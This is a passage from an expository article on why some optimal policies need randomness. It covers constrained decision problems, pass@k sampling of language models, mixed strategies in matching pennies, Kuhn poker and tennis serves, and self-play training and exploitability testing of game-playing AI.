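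They remark that randomization, which trial designers usually want, "arises naturally" from these limits, but the amount is very small. In a trial of 50 patients, a rule has to choose the next patient's treatment at 292,825 possible records, and with two limits an optimal rule exists that randomizes at no more than two of them. Conventional trials randomize every patient to make the groups comparable and to protect the result against changes over time. A designer who wants those benefits has to require the randomness separately, for example by setting a minimum probability for each treatment.

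The agent can also make its random choice once, before it starts. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses which of several projects to work on, where only the chosen project changes. With W limits on averages, the agent can act optimally by randomly picking one of W + 1 deterministic priority rules at the start and following it. A draw at the start did not help the driver, since it only averaged the payoffs of his two plans. Here the limits apply to averages, so averaging plans can satisfy them.

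The hospital can also do without a coin by alternating the two drugs from patient to patient, which gives the same averages over any even number of patients.

### Scores that depend on the whole distribution

Tossing a coin to choose between two policies only averages their expected rewards, but a nonlinear score may behave differently. A score is concave if a mix of policies always scores at least the average of its parts. With a concave score, a mix sometimes scores higher than every deterministic policy. Randomness helps if a 50–50 mix of two good policies scores higher than the better of the two.

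Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner whose clients want different minerals. Suppose there are two minerals at separate sites, the equipment can produce 10 tonnes a year at either site, and the owner's score is the smaller of the two expected amounts. Always mining the same site scores 0, while choosing the site by coin toss scores 5.

But this score uses expected amounts. If the owner tosses the coin once a year, one client gets nothing that year. If the clients judge the owner by what they receive, the owner should divide the year between the sites, which delivers 5 tonnes of each mineral without randomness. Roijers and colleagues draw the same distinction. For such scores, the best policy is a random mixture if the user allows randomness, and a deterministic policy that changes over time if not.

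### Several attempts at one question

People often ask a language model the same question several times and look for a good answer among the responses. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives this as the reason for measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then

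pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The first is right with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and the model can't tell which. It gets two independent attempts. If it always gives the first answer, it succeeds 60% of the time, because the second attempt repeats the first. If it gives the first answer with probability 0.6 on each attempt, it fails in two ways:

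- the first answer is right but both attempts give the second: 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096
- the second answer is right but both attempts give the first: 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144

It therefore succeeds 76% of the time, which is the best that two independent attempts with the same policy can do. With one attempt, matching the probabilities was the mistake people made in the guessing game. With two, it is exactly right. With more attempts, the best mix moves towards an even split:

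| Attempts | Best probability of giving the first answer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.51 | 99.9% |

The need for randomness comes from the model's uncertainty about the answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes pass@k as a concave function of the success probability p on each question. But pass@k also rises with p, so a model that can identify the right answer should give it every time, however many attempts it has. Mixing helps only when the model can't distinguish between cases with different right answers. The mix that raises success over two attempts from 60% to 76% also lowers success on a single attempt from 60% to 52%.

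Some researchers now train models on pass@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) says the main aim of this work is to keep outputs diverse so that the model explores more solutions. It also discusses max@k, a version for graded rewards that counts the best score among k answers.

Mathematical searches can also need variety. *New Records for the Hadamard Maximal Determinant Problem* (2026) looks for square grids of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. In one part of the search, an agent proposes sequences and a program checks whether each has a partner that gives a required result. The check is deterministic, so proposing a failed sequence again wastes an attempt. The researchers therefore add a KL penalty that keeps the agent's policy close to uniform over the allowed sequences.

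Independent attempts put the model in the driver's position, because it gets the same question twice with no record of its first answer. If the first answer is available on the second attempt, the model can give the other answer and succeed every time. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) allows for this by letting a learner choose its k answers one after another instead of drawing them independently. With perfect demonstrations, the number of demonstrations the learner needs falls as k rises. When attempts run at the same time, neither has access to the other's answer, but a user can number them and have the model give its first choice on attempt 1 and its second choice on attempt 2.

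## Working out the mix when there is an opponent

We can divide the work between two attempts at the same question because both serve the same goal. The players in matching pennies have opposite goals, so Even loses money if Odd can predict Even's choice. To find Even's best mix, we can calculate what each mix earns when Odd knows it and makes the best reply.

Suppose Even shows heads with probability p. If Odd shows heads, Even earns an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If Odd shows tails, Even earns an average of 1 − 2p. These are negatives of each other, so Odd can always choose the reply that makes Even lose an average of |2p − 1| pennies a round. This loss is the 0.2 pennies given earlier when p = 0.6, and it is zero only when p = 1/2.

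### Guarantees and exploitability

If the players can't randomize, the result depends on who reveals a choice first. Even loses a penny by going first and wins one by going second. If they can randomize, and whoever goes first reveals only the probabilities, Even averages 0 in either order.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. His result is the minimax theorem. Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. Then

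max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v.

On the left, the first player announces a mix and the opponent replies to it. On the right, the opponent announces first. The value of the game is v. The first player has a mix that earns at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has a mix that concedes at most v on average whatever the first player does. In larger games, a computer can find the first player's mix with a linear program that makes v as large as possible while requiring the mix to earn at least v on average against every pure strategy.

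The exploitability of a strategy is how far it can fall short of this guarantee:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y).

In matching pennies the value is 0, so showing heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1|. In a two-player zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both have zero exploitability.

Nash's existence theorem, published in 1950, also covers games that have more than two players or aren't zero-sum, but it doesn't guarantee a value that each player can secure alone.

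### Making the opponent indifferent

Matching pennies is symmetric, so an even split is easy to guess. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests language models on a lopsided version. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. A multiplier k sets Row's prize for matching on Top and Left. Each cell lists Row's prize and then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
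| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

For any k above 1, one player always gains by switching actions, so the equilibrium must be mixed. A player mixes two actions only if both earn the same, since otherwise the player would do better to drop the worse one. This gives one equation for each player.

Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. These are equal when p = 1/2.

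Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k.

The size of Row's prize therefore doesn't affect Row's mix. When k rises from 2 to 8, Row still plays Top half the time, while Column cuts Left from 1/2 to 1/8. Row's probabilities affect the equilibrium only through Column's incentives, and Column's prizes haven't changed. If Row played Top more often to chase the bigger prize, Column would always play Right and Row would never win it.

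People still play for the largest payoff. Foster cites a 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt in which 96% of the people playing Row chose Top at k = 8. A Column player who expected this would always play Right, leaving Row with an average of 1.04, compared with 1.875 at equilibrium.

### Bluffing with three cards

Poker players mix mainly by bluffing. In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a tiny version of the game with two players and three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can bet another chip or check, which means declining to bet. After a bet, the second player can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. If the second player bets, the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

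A player who faces a bet should call with the king, which can't lose, and fold the jack, which can't win. The harder decisions are how often to bluff with a jack and how often to call with a queen.

Suppose the first player has a jack. Checking loses one chip. If the second player calls with a queen with probability c, betting the jack earns

½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2c + (1 − c)] = −0.5 − 1.5c,

since the other card is equally likely to be the king or the queen. Betting and checking are equally good when c = 1/3. If the second player calls less often than that, the first player should bluff with every jack. If the second player calls more often, the first player should never bluff.

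The second player with a queen must also be indifferent between folding and calling. Folding loses one chip, while calling wins two against a jack and loses two against a king. If a fraction b of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 2b − 2(1 − b) on average, which equals −1 when b = 1/4. The first player should therefore bet a king three times as often as a jack.

The same method gives the other frequencies:

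| Decision | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| First player bets a jack | α, any number from 0 to 1/3 |
| First player bets a king | 3α |
| First player checks a queen, then calls a bet | α + 1/3 |
| Second player calls a bet with a queen | 1/3 |
| Second player bets a jack after a check | 1/3 |

After a check, the second player always bets a king and never bets a queen. The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, whatever α is, because moving first gives away information.

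After solving for indifference, we must also check that the actions left out of the mix earn no more than those in it. For example, the first player never bets a queen. Betting it would win one chip when the opponent folds a jack and lose two when the opponent calls with a king, for an average of −1/2, while checking it averages −1/3.

### Why keep a mix that earns nothing extra?

Once Odd is tossing a fair coin, Even earns an average of 0 from heads, from tails and from any mix of the two. The same happens in every mixed equilibrium, because all the actions in a player's mix must earn the same average reward against the other players' strategies. An equilibrium opponent who never changes is part of a fixed environment, where a deterministic policy is enough, so reward alone gives the player no reason to keep mixing.

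Even should keep the equilibrium mix because Odd could exploit a departure from it. If Even starts always showing heads, its average payoff stays at 0 until Odd notices, then falls to −1. An agent trained only against a frozen opponent never incurs that loss, so it can drift away from the equilibrium without any fall in reward.

An equilibrium mix can also fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies, a fair coin averages 0 however Odd plays, even if Odd shows heads 80% of the time. In poker, an equilibrium player can profit from some mistakes, namely plays that the opponent's equilibrium mix never uses. In Kuhn's game, for example, a first player who calls a bet with a jack loses two chips instead of the one lost by folding.

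This indifference also makes it hard to say why a real person would stick to exact probabilities. In 1973, John Harsanyi proposed an explanation now known as purification. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons the other player can't see. Each player then follows a deterministic rule based on those private reasons, but their choices look like a random mix to the opponent.

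In the lopsided game with k = 8, suppose Row gets a small private bonus for playing Top, equally likely to be any amount from −0.1 to 0.1, and Column gets a separate bonus of the same kind for playing Left. At equilibrium, Row plays Top whenever the bonus is above about −0.007, which happens 54% of the time. Column plays Left whenever the bonus is above about 0.075, which happens 12.6% of the time. If the bonuses range only from −0.01 to 0.01, the frequencies are 50.4% and 12.5%. As the range shrinks to zero, they approach the equilibrium mix of 1/2 and 1/8, even though neither player randomizes. Harsanyi proved that equilibrium mixes can be approximated this way in almost all finite games when the players' private variations are independent.

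The economist Ariel Rubinstein doubts that this settles what a mixed strategy means. He argues that people usually give reasons for their choices, and that it is hard to accept that deliberate decisions depend on details that barely matter to the person deciding. For example, if a manager's choice depends on what he had for breakfast, a change of diet could disrupt the equilibrium. Rubinstein therefore wants anyone who explains a mix through hidden reasons to identify them. His objection concerns explanations of human behaviour, whereas a programmer can have a program draw a random number.

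### The timing test

Randomness can protect a player only if the opponent has to commit before seeing the result of the draw. Matching pennies shows how much depends on what Odd knows:

| What Odd knows when choosing | Even's best policy | Even's average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Even, and Odd shows heads 80% of the time | Always heads | +0.6 |
| Even's probabilities, but not the coin Even will show | A fair coin | 0 |
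| The coin Even has shown | No policy helps | −1 |

Chess and Go have deterministic optimal strategies because the players move in turn and see the whole board. An opponent sees each move before replying, so choosing it at random doesn't hide it. We can prove that these strategies exist by working backwards from the end of the game, as in Bellman's method. In a position where every move ends the game, the player to move picks the best result. That result becomes the position's value, and the player one move earlier can treat reaching the position as ending the game with that result. Repeating this step gives a best move in every position, provided the rules stop the game from going on forever. The argument also works for games with dice, such as backgammon, if both players see each roll before they move.

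Nobody knows a perfect strategy for chess or Go. An imperfect program that always plays the same way can lose repeatedly to an opponent who has found one winning line. Varying its moves may help such a program, though a perfect player wouldn't need to.

Players generally need to mix when they can't see each other's cards, as in poker, or each other's choices, as in simultaneous-move games. But if one action is best whatever the opponent does, the player should take it every time. More generally, a deterministic strategy is enough in a zero-sum game if the best result a player can guarantee without mixing equals the value of the game.

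### Uncertain rules as an opponent

An agent that doesn't know the exact rules of its environment may plan for the worst case. In a robust MDP, the agent has a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return. We can treat this as a game against an adversary who chooses the probabilities.

In the three-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 with probability 1 − p. An agent that always takes action 1 earns 0.95 in the worst case, when p = 0.2, and one that always takes action 2 earns the same in its worst case, when p = 0.8. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, and earns 2.37.

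The coin helps because a single p governs both actions, so the adversary can't make both bad at once. This uncertainty is s-rectangular: the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. Under sa-rectangular uncertainty, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action. It could then make both actions lead to the good state only 20% of the time, so every policy would earn 0.95 and the coin wouldn't help.

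Grand-Clément proves that a deterministic policy is always enough under sa-rectangular uncertainty if the set of possible probabilities is closed. The adversary can prepare the worst outcome for each action in advance, so the value of the game is the same whether the adversary moves before or after the agent. Under s-rectangular uncertainty the agent may have to randomize, but the number of actions it needs in a state is at most one more than the number of independent ways the adversary can vary the probabilities there. In the example only p can vary, so the agent needs at most two actions.

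*Beyond discounted returns* by Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) makes the connection with chess explicit. It rewrites the sa-rectangular problem as a game in which the agent picks an action, and the adversary sees it and then picks the transition probabilities. Only one player controls each position, as in chess. The paper also shows that in s-rectangular problems, an optimal policy may not exist when the agent maximizes its long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. Where one does exist, it may have to depend on more than the current state.

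The right model depends on what can react to the agent's action. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and Si (2025) give the example of a business that orders stock before it knows the demand. An sa-rectangular model would allow demand to be low whenever the order was large and high whenever the order was small. They consider this unrealistic because customers don't respond to the size of the order, so an s-rectangular model fits better.

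Designers may prefer a deterministic policy even when a randomized one would earn more. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) point out that random treatment choices could create legal liability in health care, and that pedestrians would find a randomizing car hard to predict. They study an adversary that can make only a limited number of changes. In one example, an even mix of two actions guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, while no deterministic policy guarantees more than 0. When the adversary can change only the rewards, a computer can find the best randomized policy efficiently, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, even with two steps and one changed reward.

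### Do professionals mix correctly?

Tennis serves and soccer penalties resemble matching pennies, since the receiver or goalkeeper tries to match the other player's direction. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, illustrate the serve with made-up chances of the server winning the point:

| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve to the left** | 58% | 79% |
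| **Serve to the right** | 73% | 49% |

By the indifference method, the receiver should guess left two-thirds of the time and the server should serve left 53% of the time. The server then wins 65% of points whether serving left or right.

In real matches, researchers can't observe these four probabilities or the receiver's guesses. But they can check whether the server wins equally often in each direction, as an equilibrium requires. A difference would mean that the receiver was guessing in the wrong proportions, and that the server could win more points by serving more often in the more successful direction.

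Walker and Wooders analysed ten major men's matches, with about 3,000 first serves. They split each match into four cases by server and side of the court, for 40 cases in all. They rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in one case, when chance alone would produce about two rejections. A joint test of all 40 cases gave a p-value of 0.852, which is no evidence against equal win rates. When they applied the same approach to a laboratory card game played by 50 people, they rejected equal win rates for 10 of the players at the 5% level.

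The tennis players were less good at being unpredictable from one serve to the next. They switched direction more often than they would have in a random sequence, a common mistake when people try to act randomly. A receiver could in principle exploit this pattern, even if the server's overall proportions were right.

These tests could miss moderate mistakes. If every receiver in the example guessed left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the joint test would detect it only 58% of the time. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) therefore used a more powerful test and nearly 500,000 serves from over 3,000 matches. Men's win rates still fitted the equilibrium, while women's fitted less well, mainly because of matches with lower-ranked receivers. Neither group's serve directions were independent over time.

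Studies of soccer penalties have fewer observations. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, found that players' success rates did not differ detectably between strategies and that their choices were independent over time. Gauriot and colleagues report that his data covered 1,417 kicks and that a test at the 5% level rejected equal scoring rates for 2 of 22 kickers. They caution that he combined kicks against different goalkeepers, and the right mix may depend on the goalkeeper. They also cite a laboratory study in which soccer professionals played close to equilibrium in abstract games, and a later study that failed to replicate this result.

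More detailed models of tennis show larger departures from equilibrium. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) added serves aimed at the receiver's body and allowed the results to depend on the score and the last two serve directions. The researchers rejected the hypothesis of equal win rates across serve directions for most of the elite servers they studied. They estimated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing the best direction each time.

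That estimate assumes Djokovic keeps returning serve as before. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend the strategy, because it is deterministic and receivers would eventually learn it. They also calculated mixed strategies that still improve on the servers' actual play but are harder for a receiver to detect.

Averages over a whole match can also hide predictable behaviour. *Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) examines ten of the best servers in men's tennis and separates points where the server is at risk of losing the service game, or the set in a tie-break, from the rest. With this split, the study rejects the standard equilibrium model for the group at 99% confidence, while most of the tests without it find nothing significant. Eight of the ten players tended to save their better serves for the important points. That could be sensible if a serve works less well once the receiver gets used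 to it. In that case, the mistake is in the model, which treats every point as a separate game.

Professionals therefore seem to get their proportions roughly right, but their choices still contain patterns that an opponent could learn. An agent with the right average mix can be predictable for the same reason.

### More players and shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee fails when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed.

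The lopsided game is an example, since the prizes add up to 9 in one cell and 3 in the others when k = 8. In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time. This earns Row 1.875 against Column's equilibrium mix, but only 1.5 if Column always plays Right. Row could guarantee 1.875 by playing Top 1/8 of the time. But this mix isn't part of the equilibrium, because Column would respond by always playing Left.

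Some games also have several equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If one yields, the driver who goes ahead gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they get 3 each, and if both go ahead, they get 0. In one equilibrium the first driver always yields, and in another the second always does. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each yields with probability 2/3 and earns 2.67 on average. If each driver follows the equilibrium in which the other yields, they both go ahead and get nothing. They can avoid this without randomizing if they agree on who yields. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

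With three players, the guarantee can fail even in a zero-sum game. Suppose three people each show a coin, and anyone whose coin differs from the other two pays each of them a penny. If all three toss fair coins independently, nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and everyone averages 0. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side, chosen at random each round, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one penny a round, whatever strategy they use.

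In such games there may be no single value against which to measure one player's exploitability. Researchers can instead take a set of strategies, one per player, and add up how much each player could gain by changing strategy alone. A total of zero means the set is a Nash equilibrium, but a player may still do worse if the others change their strategies together.

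## Training a game player to a mix and testing for exploitability

A linear program can solve a small game, but a game like Stratego has far too many situations to list, so an AI player has to learn its mix by playing. Training against a fixed opponent won't teach it to mix, because playing a fixed opponent is a one-agent problem.

In rock-paper-scissors, where the loser pays the winner 1, a program trained against an opponent who shows rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each, would learn to always show paper. It would then lose every round once the opponent switched to scissors.

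### Why self-play goes round in circles

In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it changes as the learner does. Suppose each new version is a best response to the previous one. If the first always shows rock, the second always shows paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, even though each new one seems to be an improvement because it beats its predecessor in every round.

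Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Let p and q be the probabilities that Even and Odd show heads in matching pennies. Even's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and Odd's is the negative of that. Gradient training therefore raises p when q is above 1/2 and lowers q when p is above 1/2. Suppose each step adds 0.1(q − 1/2) to p and subtracts 0.1(p − 1/2) from q.

Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, Odd shows heads less often, so Even does too. Once p falls below 1/2, Odd starts showing heads more often and Even follows. After about 63 steps, the pair (p, q) has circled the equilibrium once, but its distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.10 to 0.14 because each step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) note in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* that plain gradient training of this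 kind cycles or diverges at any step size.

### Averaging over past play

The players circle around the equilibrium, so the average of their past play may be close to it even when their current play isn't. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, uses this idea. In each round, the learner plays a best response to the average of all past play. In rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself, starting with rock and switching moves whenever two tie for best, it plays as follows:

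| Round | Move | Rocks, papers, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1/7 |

The moves still cycle, and an opponent who played the right counter would win every round against a player who kept repeating the latest move. But after ten rounds the history contains four rocks, three papers and three scissors, and a player who picks moves at random from that history loses at most 0.1 per round on average.

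*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains how to play such an average in a game with many moves. The player picks one of its past versions at random before the game starts and uses it for the whole game.

A related method, double oracle, keeps a pool of strategies, finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to that pool, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. Starting from rock, it adds paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the method adds scissors next. The equilibrium of the full pool is the even mix. In a large game, both methods take a lot of computation because finding each best response requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem.

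Regret minimization avoids computing best responses. A player's regret after T rounds is the extra amount that the best single fixed strategy would have earned against the opponent's actual play. Let xₜ and yₜ be the players' mixes in round t, and let x̄ and ȳ be their averages over all T rounds. The payoff u is linear in each mix, so playing x in every round would have earned T × u(x, ȳ). The regrets are therefore

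first player: T × max over x of u(x, ȳ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

second player: Σ u(xₜ, yₜ) − T × min over y of u(x̄, y).

When we add them, the sums over actual play cancel. Dividing by T, and adding and subtracting the value of the game v, gives

total regret / T = [max over x of u(x, ȳ) − v] + [v − min over y of u(x̄, y)].

The two brackets are the exploitabilities of ȳ and x̄. Neither can be negative, so if the players' total regret per round approaches zero, both average strategies approach equilibrium. Regret matching, a simple rule that achieves this, plays each action with probability proportional to its regret so far and ignores actions with negative regret.

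Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, applies such a rule separately at each decision point in a game with hidden information. It weights the results at each point by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves would lead there if the player tried to reach it.

For example, suppose the second player in Kuhn's poker game holds a queen and faces a bet. The first player currently bets every king and half the jacks. Each of these two deals has a probability of 1/6, so the weighted values are

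- call: 1/6 × 1/2 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −1/6
- fold: −(1/6 × 1/2 + 1/6) = −1/4

If the second player currently calls half the time, the mix is worth −5/24. The regret for calling rises by 1/24, the regret for folding falls by 1/24, and the second player will call more often. Keeping regret low at every decision point keeps it low for the whole game, so the average strategies approach equilibrium.

CFR usually needs fewer rounds than fictitious play. When Rudolph and colleagues ran both for 512 rounds on a small board game with hidden moves, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for CFR and 0.001 for a version of CFR that gives early rounds less weight. But all these methods guarantee only that the average policy converges, which is awkward for a neural network because its parameters store only the current policy. Versions of CFR for neural networks may also have to reweight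 sampled games in a way that makes the training signal very noisy.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Another approach makes the current policy converge by adding a pull towards a fixed reference policy. In magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm that Sokota and colleagues studied, each update chooses the policy π that maximizes

average of q(a) under π − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, πₜ).

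Here q(a) is the current value of action a, ρ is the reference policy or "magnet", and πₜ is the current policy. The coefficient α sets the strength of the pull, and η sets the step size. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to

[πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

The exponential factor favors actions with high values. If ρ is uniform, its factor is the same for every action and makes no difference, while the outer exponent, which is below 1, makes the probabilities slightly more even at each step.

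In matching pennies with η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, this pull is stronger than the outward drift. The players still circle the equilibrium, but one trip around now reduces their distance to it from 0.10 to about 0.04. Sokota and colleagues prove that when α is positive and the steps are small enough, play approaches a single end point exponentially fast.

That end point is the equilibrium of a different game, one that also penalizes players for moving away from the reference. In matching pennies, the even mix is the equilibrium of both games, but usually the two equilibria differ. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a lopsided version in which the first player earns 1 if both show heads, 2 if both show tails and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, each player shows heads two-thirds of the time. With a uniform reference and α = 0.2,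 the first player shows heads only 61% of the time, which gives an exploitability of 0.056. With α = 0.05, the figures are 65% and 0.012.

A trainer can reduce this bias by lowering α during training, or by replacing the reference with the latest solution and solving again. In the lopsided game with α = 0.2, the two players' combined exploitability is 0.086 with the uniform reference, 0.025 after one replacement and 0.011 after two.

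DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, moves its reference in this way. Stratego players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, so they need to bluff. DeepNash's training method, regularized Nash dynamics, pulls each player toward the reference by adjusting the rewards. A player loses reward for departing from the reference and gains reward when the opponent does, which keeps the game zero-sum.

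Sources disagree about whether convergence is guaranteed when the reference moves or α shrinks. Kubicek and colleagues write that this kind of method converges to a Nash equilibrium with either change, at least when the algorithm works with strategies for the whole game. *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence result is known for magnetic mirror descent in either case.

### Do ordinary methods work?

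Magnetic mirror descent resembles the policy gradient methods that engineers already use for single agents, which adjust a policy directly to raise expected reward. Many of these methods also limit the size of each update and add an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. Researchers had long assumed that such methods fail in games with hidden information and that these games require specialized methods.

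Rudolph and colleagues tested this by comparing three general policy gradient methods, including magnetic mirror descent and the widely used PPO, with four specialized methods based on fictitious play, double oracle, CFR and DeepNash's approach. The five test games were a dice game with bluffing and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. For each game, the researchers ran every method three times with each of 50 settings, then ten more times with each of its five best settings, for a total of 7,000 runs.

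The general methods matched or beat the specialized ones. The methods based on fictitious play and on DeepNash came close in some games, while the one based on CFR wasn't competitive in any. The double-oracle method did poorly in most games but sometimes found an equilibrium in 3×3 Dark Hex. In that game the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, even without seeing the opponent's moves, so games with hidden information don't always require mixed strategies.

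Earlier attempts may have failed because the entropy bonus was too small. Coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the best average results, whereas the defaults in popular software libraries, which suit single-agent problems, range from 0 to 0.01.

Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result and did the tuning themselves, though they published every run. They caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and that all methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped after 10 million steps. The experiment shows that well-tuned general methods can work in such games, but not that they are always better than specialized ones.

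Results from larger games also support the simpler approach. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that plays far better than the best humans and was built for a few thousand dollars. Earlier attempts by others had cost millions without matching top players.

AlphaStar trained against a league of past versions and of agents that searched for its weaknesses. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game where players see only the area near their own territory. Instead of using a league, the agent trained only against its current self, with an entropy bonus and a reward for winning. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month test and beat the two strongest human players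 189–67 and 32–18.

Straka and colleagues also found a benefit from averaging. They deployed a network whose parameters were a running average over roughly the last thousand training steps. From step 4,000 on, it was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network. The theorem about regret applies to averaging strategies, not parameters, so it doesn't cover this result. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged network retains skills against opponents the current network no longer meets.

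### Training during the game

A program can also keep training during a game, starting from the current position. This is risky when information is hidden, because the training has to rely on an assumption about how the opponent played up to that point.

Suppose the second player in the lopsided game chooses heads or tails and hides the coin before the first player chooses. If the first player assumes that the second follows the equilibrium, it expects the hidden coin to show heads with probability 2/3, and either reply earns 2/3 on average. Further training could then settle on always showing heads, which earns nothing once the second player switches to tails.

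One of the two protections Kubicek and colleagues examine lets the opponent choose, before the extra training game begins, between continuing and taking the payoff available against the program's original strategy. If a change in strategy made the program weaker against some hidden choice, the opponent would continue in exactly that case, so training has to account for that weakness. At equilibrium, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the original.

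The other protection keeps the original strategy as a fixed reference. If the original pair of strategies has exploitability ε and the largest payoff is M, the exploitability after training on the whole game is at most

ε + M × √(4ε/α).

A pair of strategies that starts at equilibrium therefore stays there. The bound is weaker in practice, because a program that trains only from the current position can still become more exploitable in the full game. A moving reference removes bias in ordinary self-play but is harmful here. In tests on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it let the policy drift towards an exploitable best response.

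In three small games, extra training made weak starting strategies much less exploitable. When the opponent had the option to stop, the training made the strongest starting strategies slightly more exploitable in two of the games, probably because of sampling noise and too little training time. In a large version of Battleship, programs that trained during play won over 80% of games against programs that didn't. The method without a safety guarantee often won more than the method with one, but these matches measured strength against one kind of opponent, not the worst case.

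In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) achieved superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where much of the opponent's position is hidden, by searching ahead during the game.

### Measuring exploitability

Tournament results can't show that a player is hard to exploit. A program that always plays rock would top a league of scissors players. To measure exploitability, we have to freeze the program and look for the opponent that scores highest against it.

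Against a frozen program, the tester needs to consider only deterministic replies. In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best reply by working backwards from the end and weighting each hidden position by its probability.

Rudolph and colleagues made it practical to measure exact exploitability in games with up to 29 billion states by grouping positions that look the same to a player and calculating payoffs only as needed. One test takes about 30 to 90 seconds. Earlier studies mostly measured exact exploitability in games with only hundreds or thousands of decision points, where a program can memorize almost every situation.

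In larger games, the tester can train an adversary against the frozen program. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent may exist. A failed attack therefore shows only that this method found no weakness with the computing power used.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

A Go program can be exploitable even though a perfect player could play Go without randomizing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The adversaries used ordinary legal moves and could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict its replies.

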